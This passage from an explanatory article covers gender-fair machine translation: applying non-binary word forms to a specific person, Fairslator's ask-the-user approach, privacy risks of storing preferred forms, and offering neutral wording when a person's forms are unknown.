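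A glossary normally matches words, so an entry that turns "director" into "direttorə" would change the word for every director in the text. The entry has to apply only to Alex, and the software has to recognise when "the director" means Alex. A separate dictionary can then supply the word, but it doesn't identify whom the word should be used for. *Gender-fair Machine Translation* (2024) describes such a dictionary for German, which a community of users created and the researchers extended.

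Fairslator asks the user instead. The current version translates from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. Michal Měchura outlines a new open-source version in *GITT 2026* that would let users accept each rewrite with one click. The plan mentions changing the "gender" of a translation but not non-binary forms, though outside developers will be able to add modules for particular languages.

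All three features involve a privacy risk. A record such as "Alex: schwa" doesn't include Alex's gender, but anyone who sees it may infer, rightly or wrongly, that Alex is non-binary. Readers of the finished translation may infer the same from the new form. If Alex uses that form among friends but not at work, a hospital that copies it from a private message to its staff page could expose something Alex wanted to keep private.

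Developers can reduce the risk by storing the preferred form without a gender label, keeping it with one document instead of in a permanent profile, and letting the person see and delete it. The software leaves the smallest record if it asks for the form and then discards the answer after translating, but the user has to answer again for the next text.

None of this helps much with people nobody can ask, such as a stranger in a news report or someone who has died. If they have publicly stated which forms they use in the target language, the translator can use those. If the source only has "they", the user often can't tell which forms to use. The question therefore needs an "I don't know" option that leads to neutral wording, so that users don't have to guess someone's gender to finish a translation.
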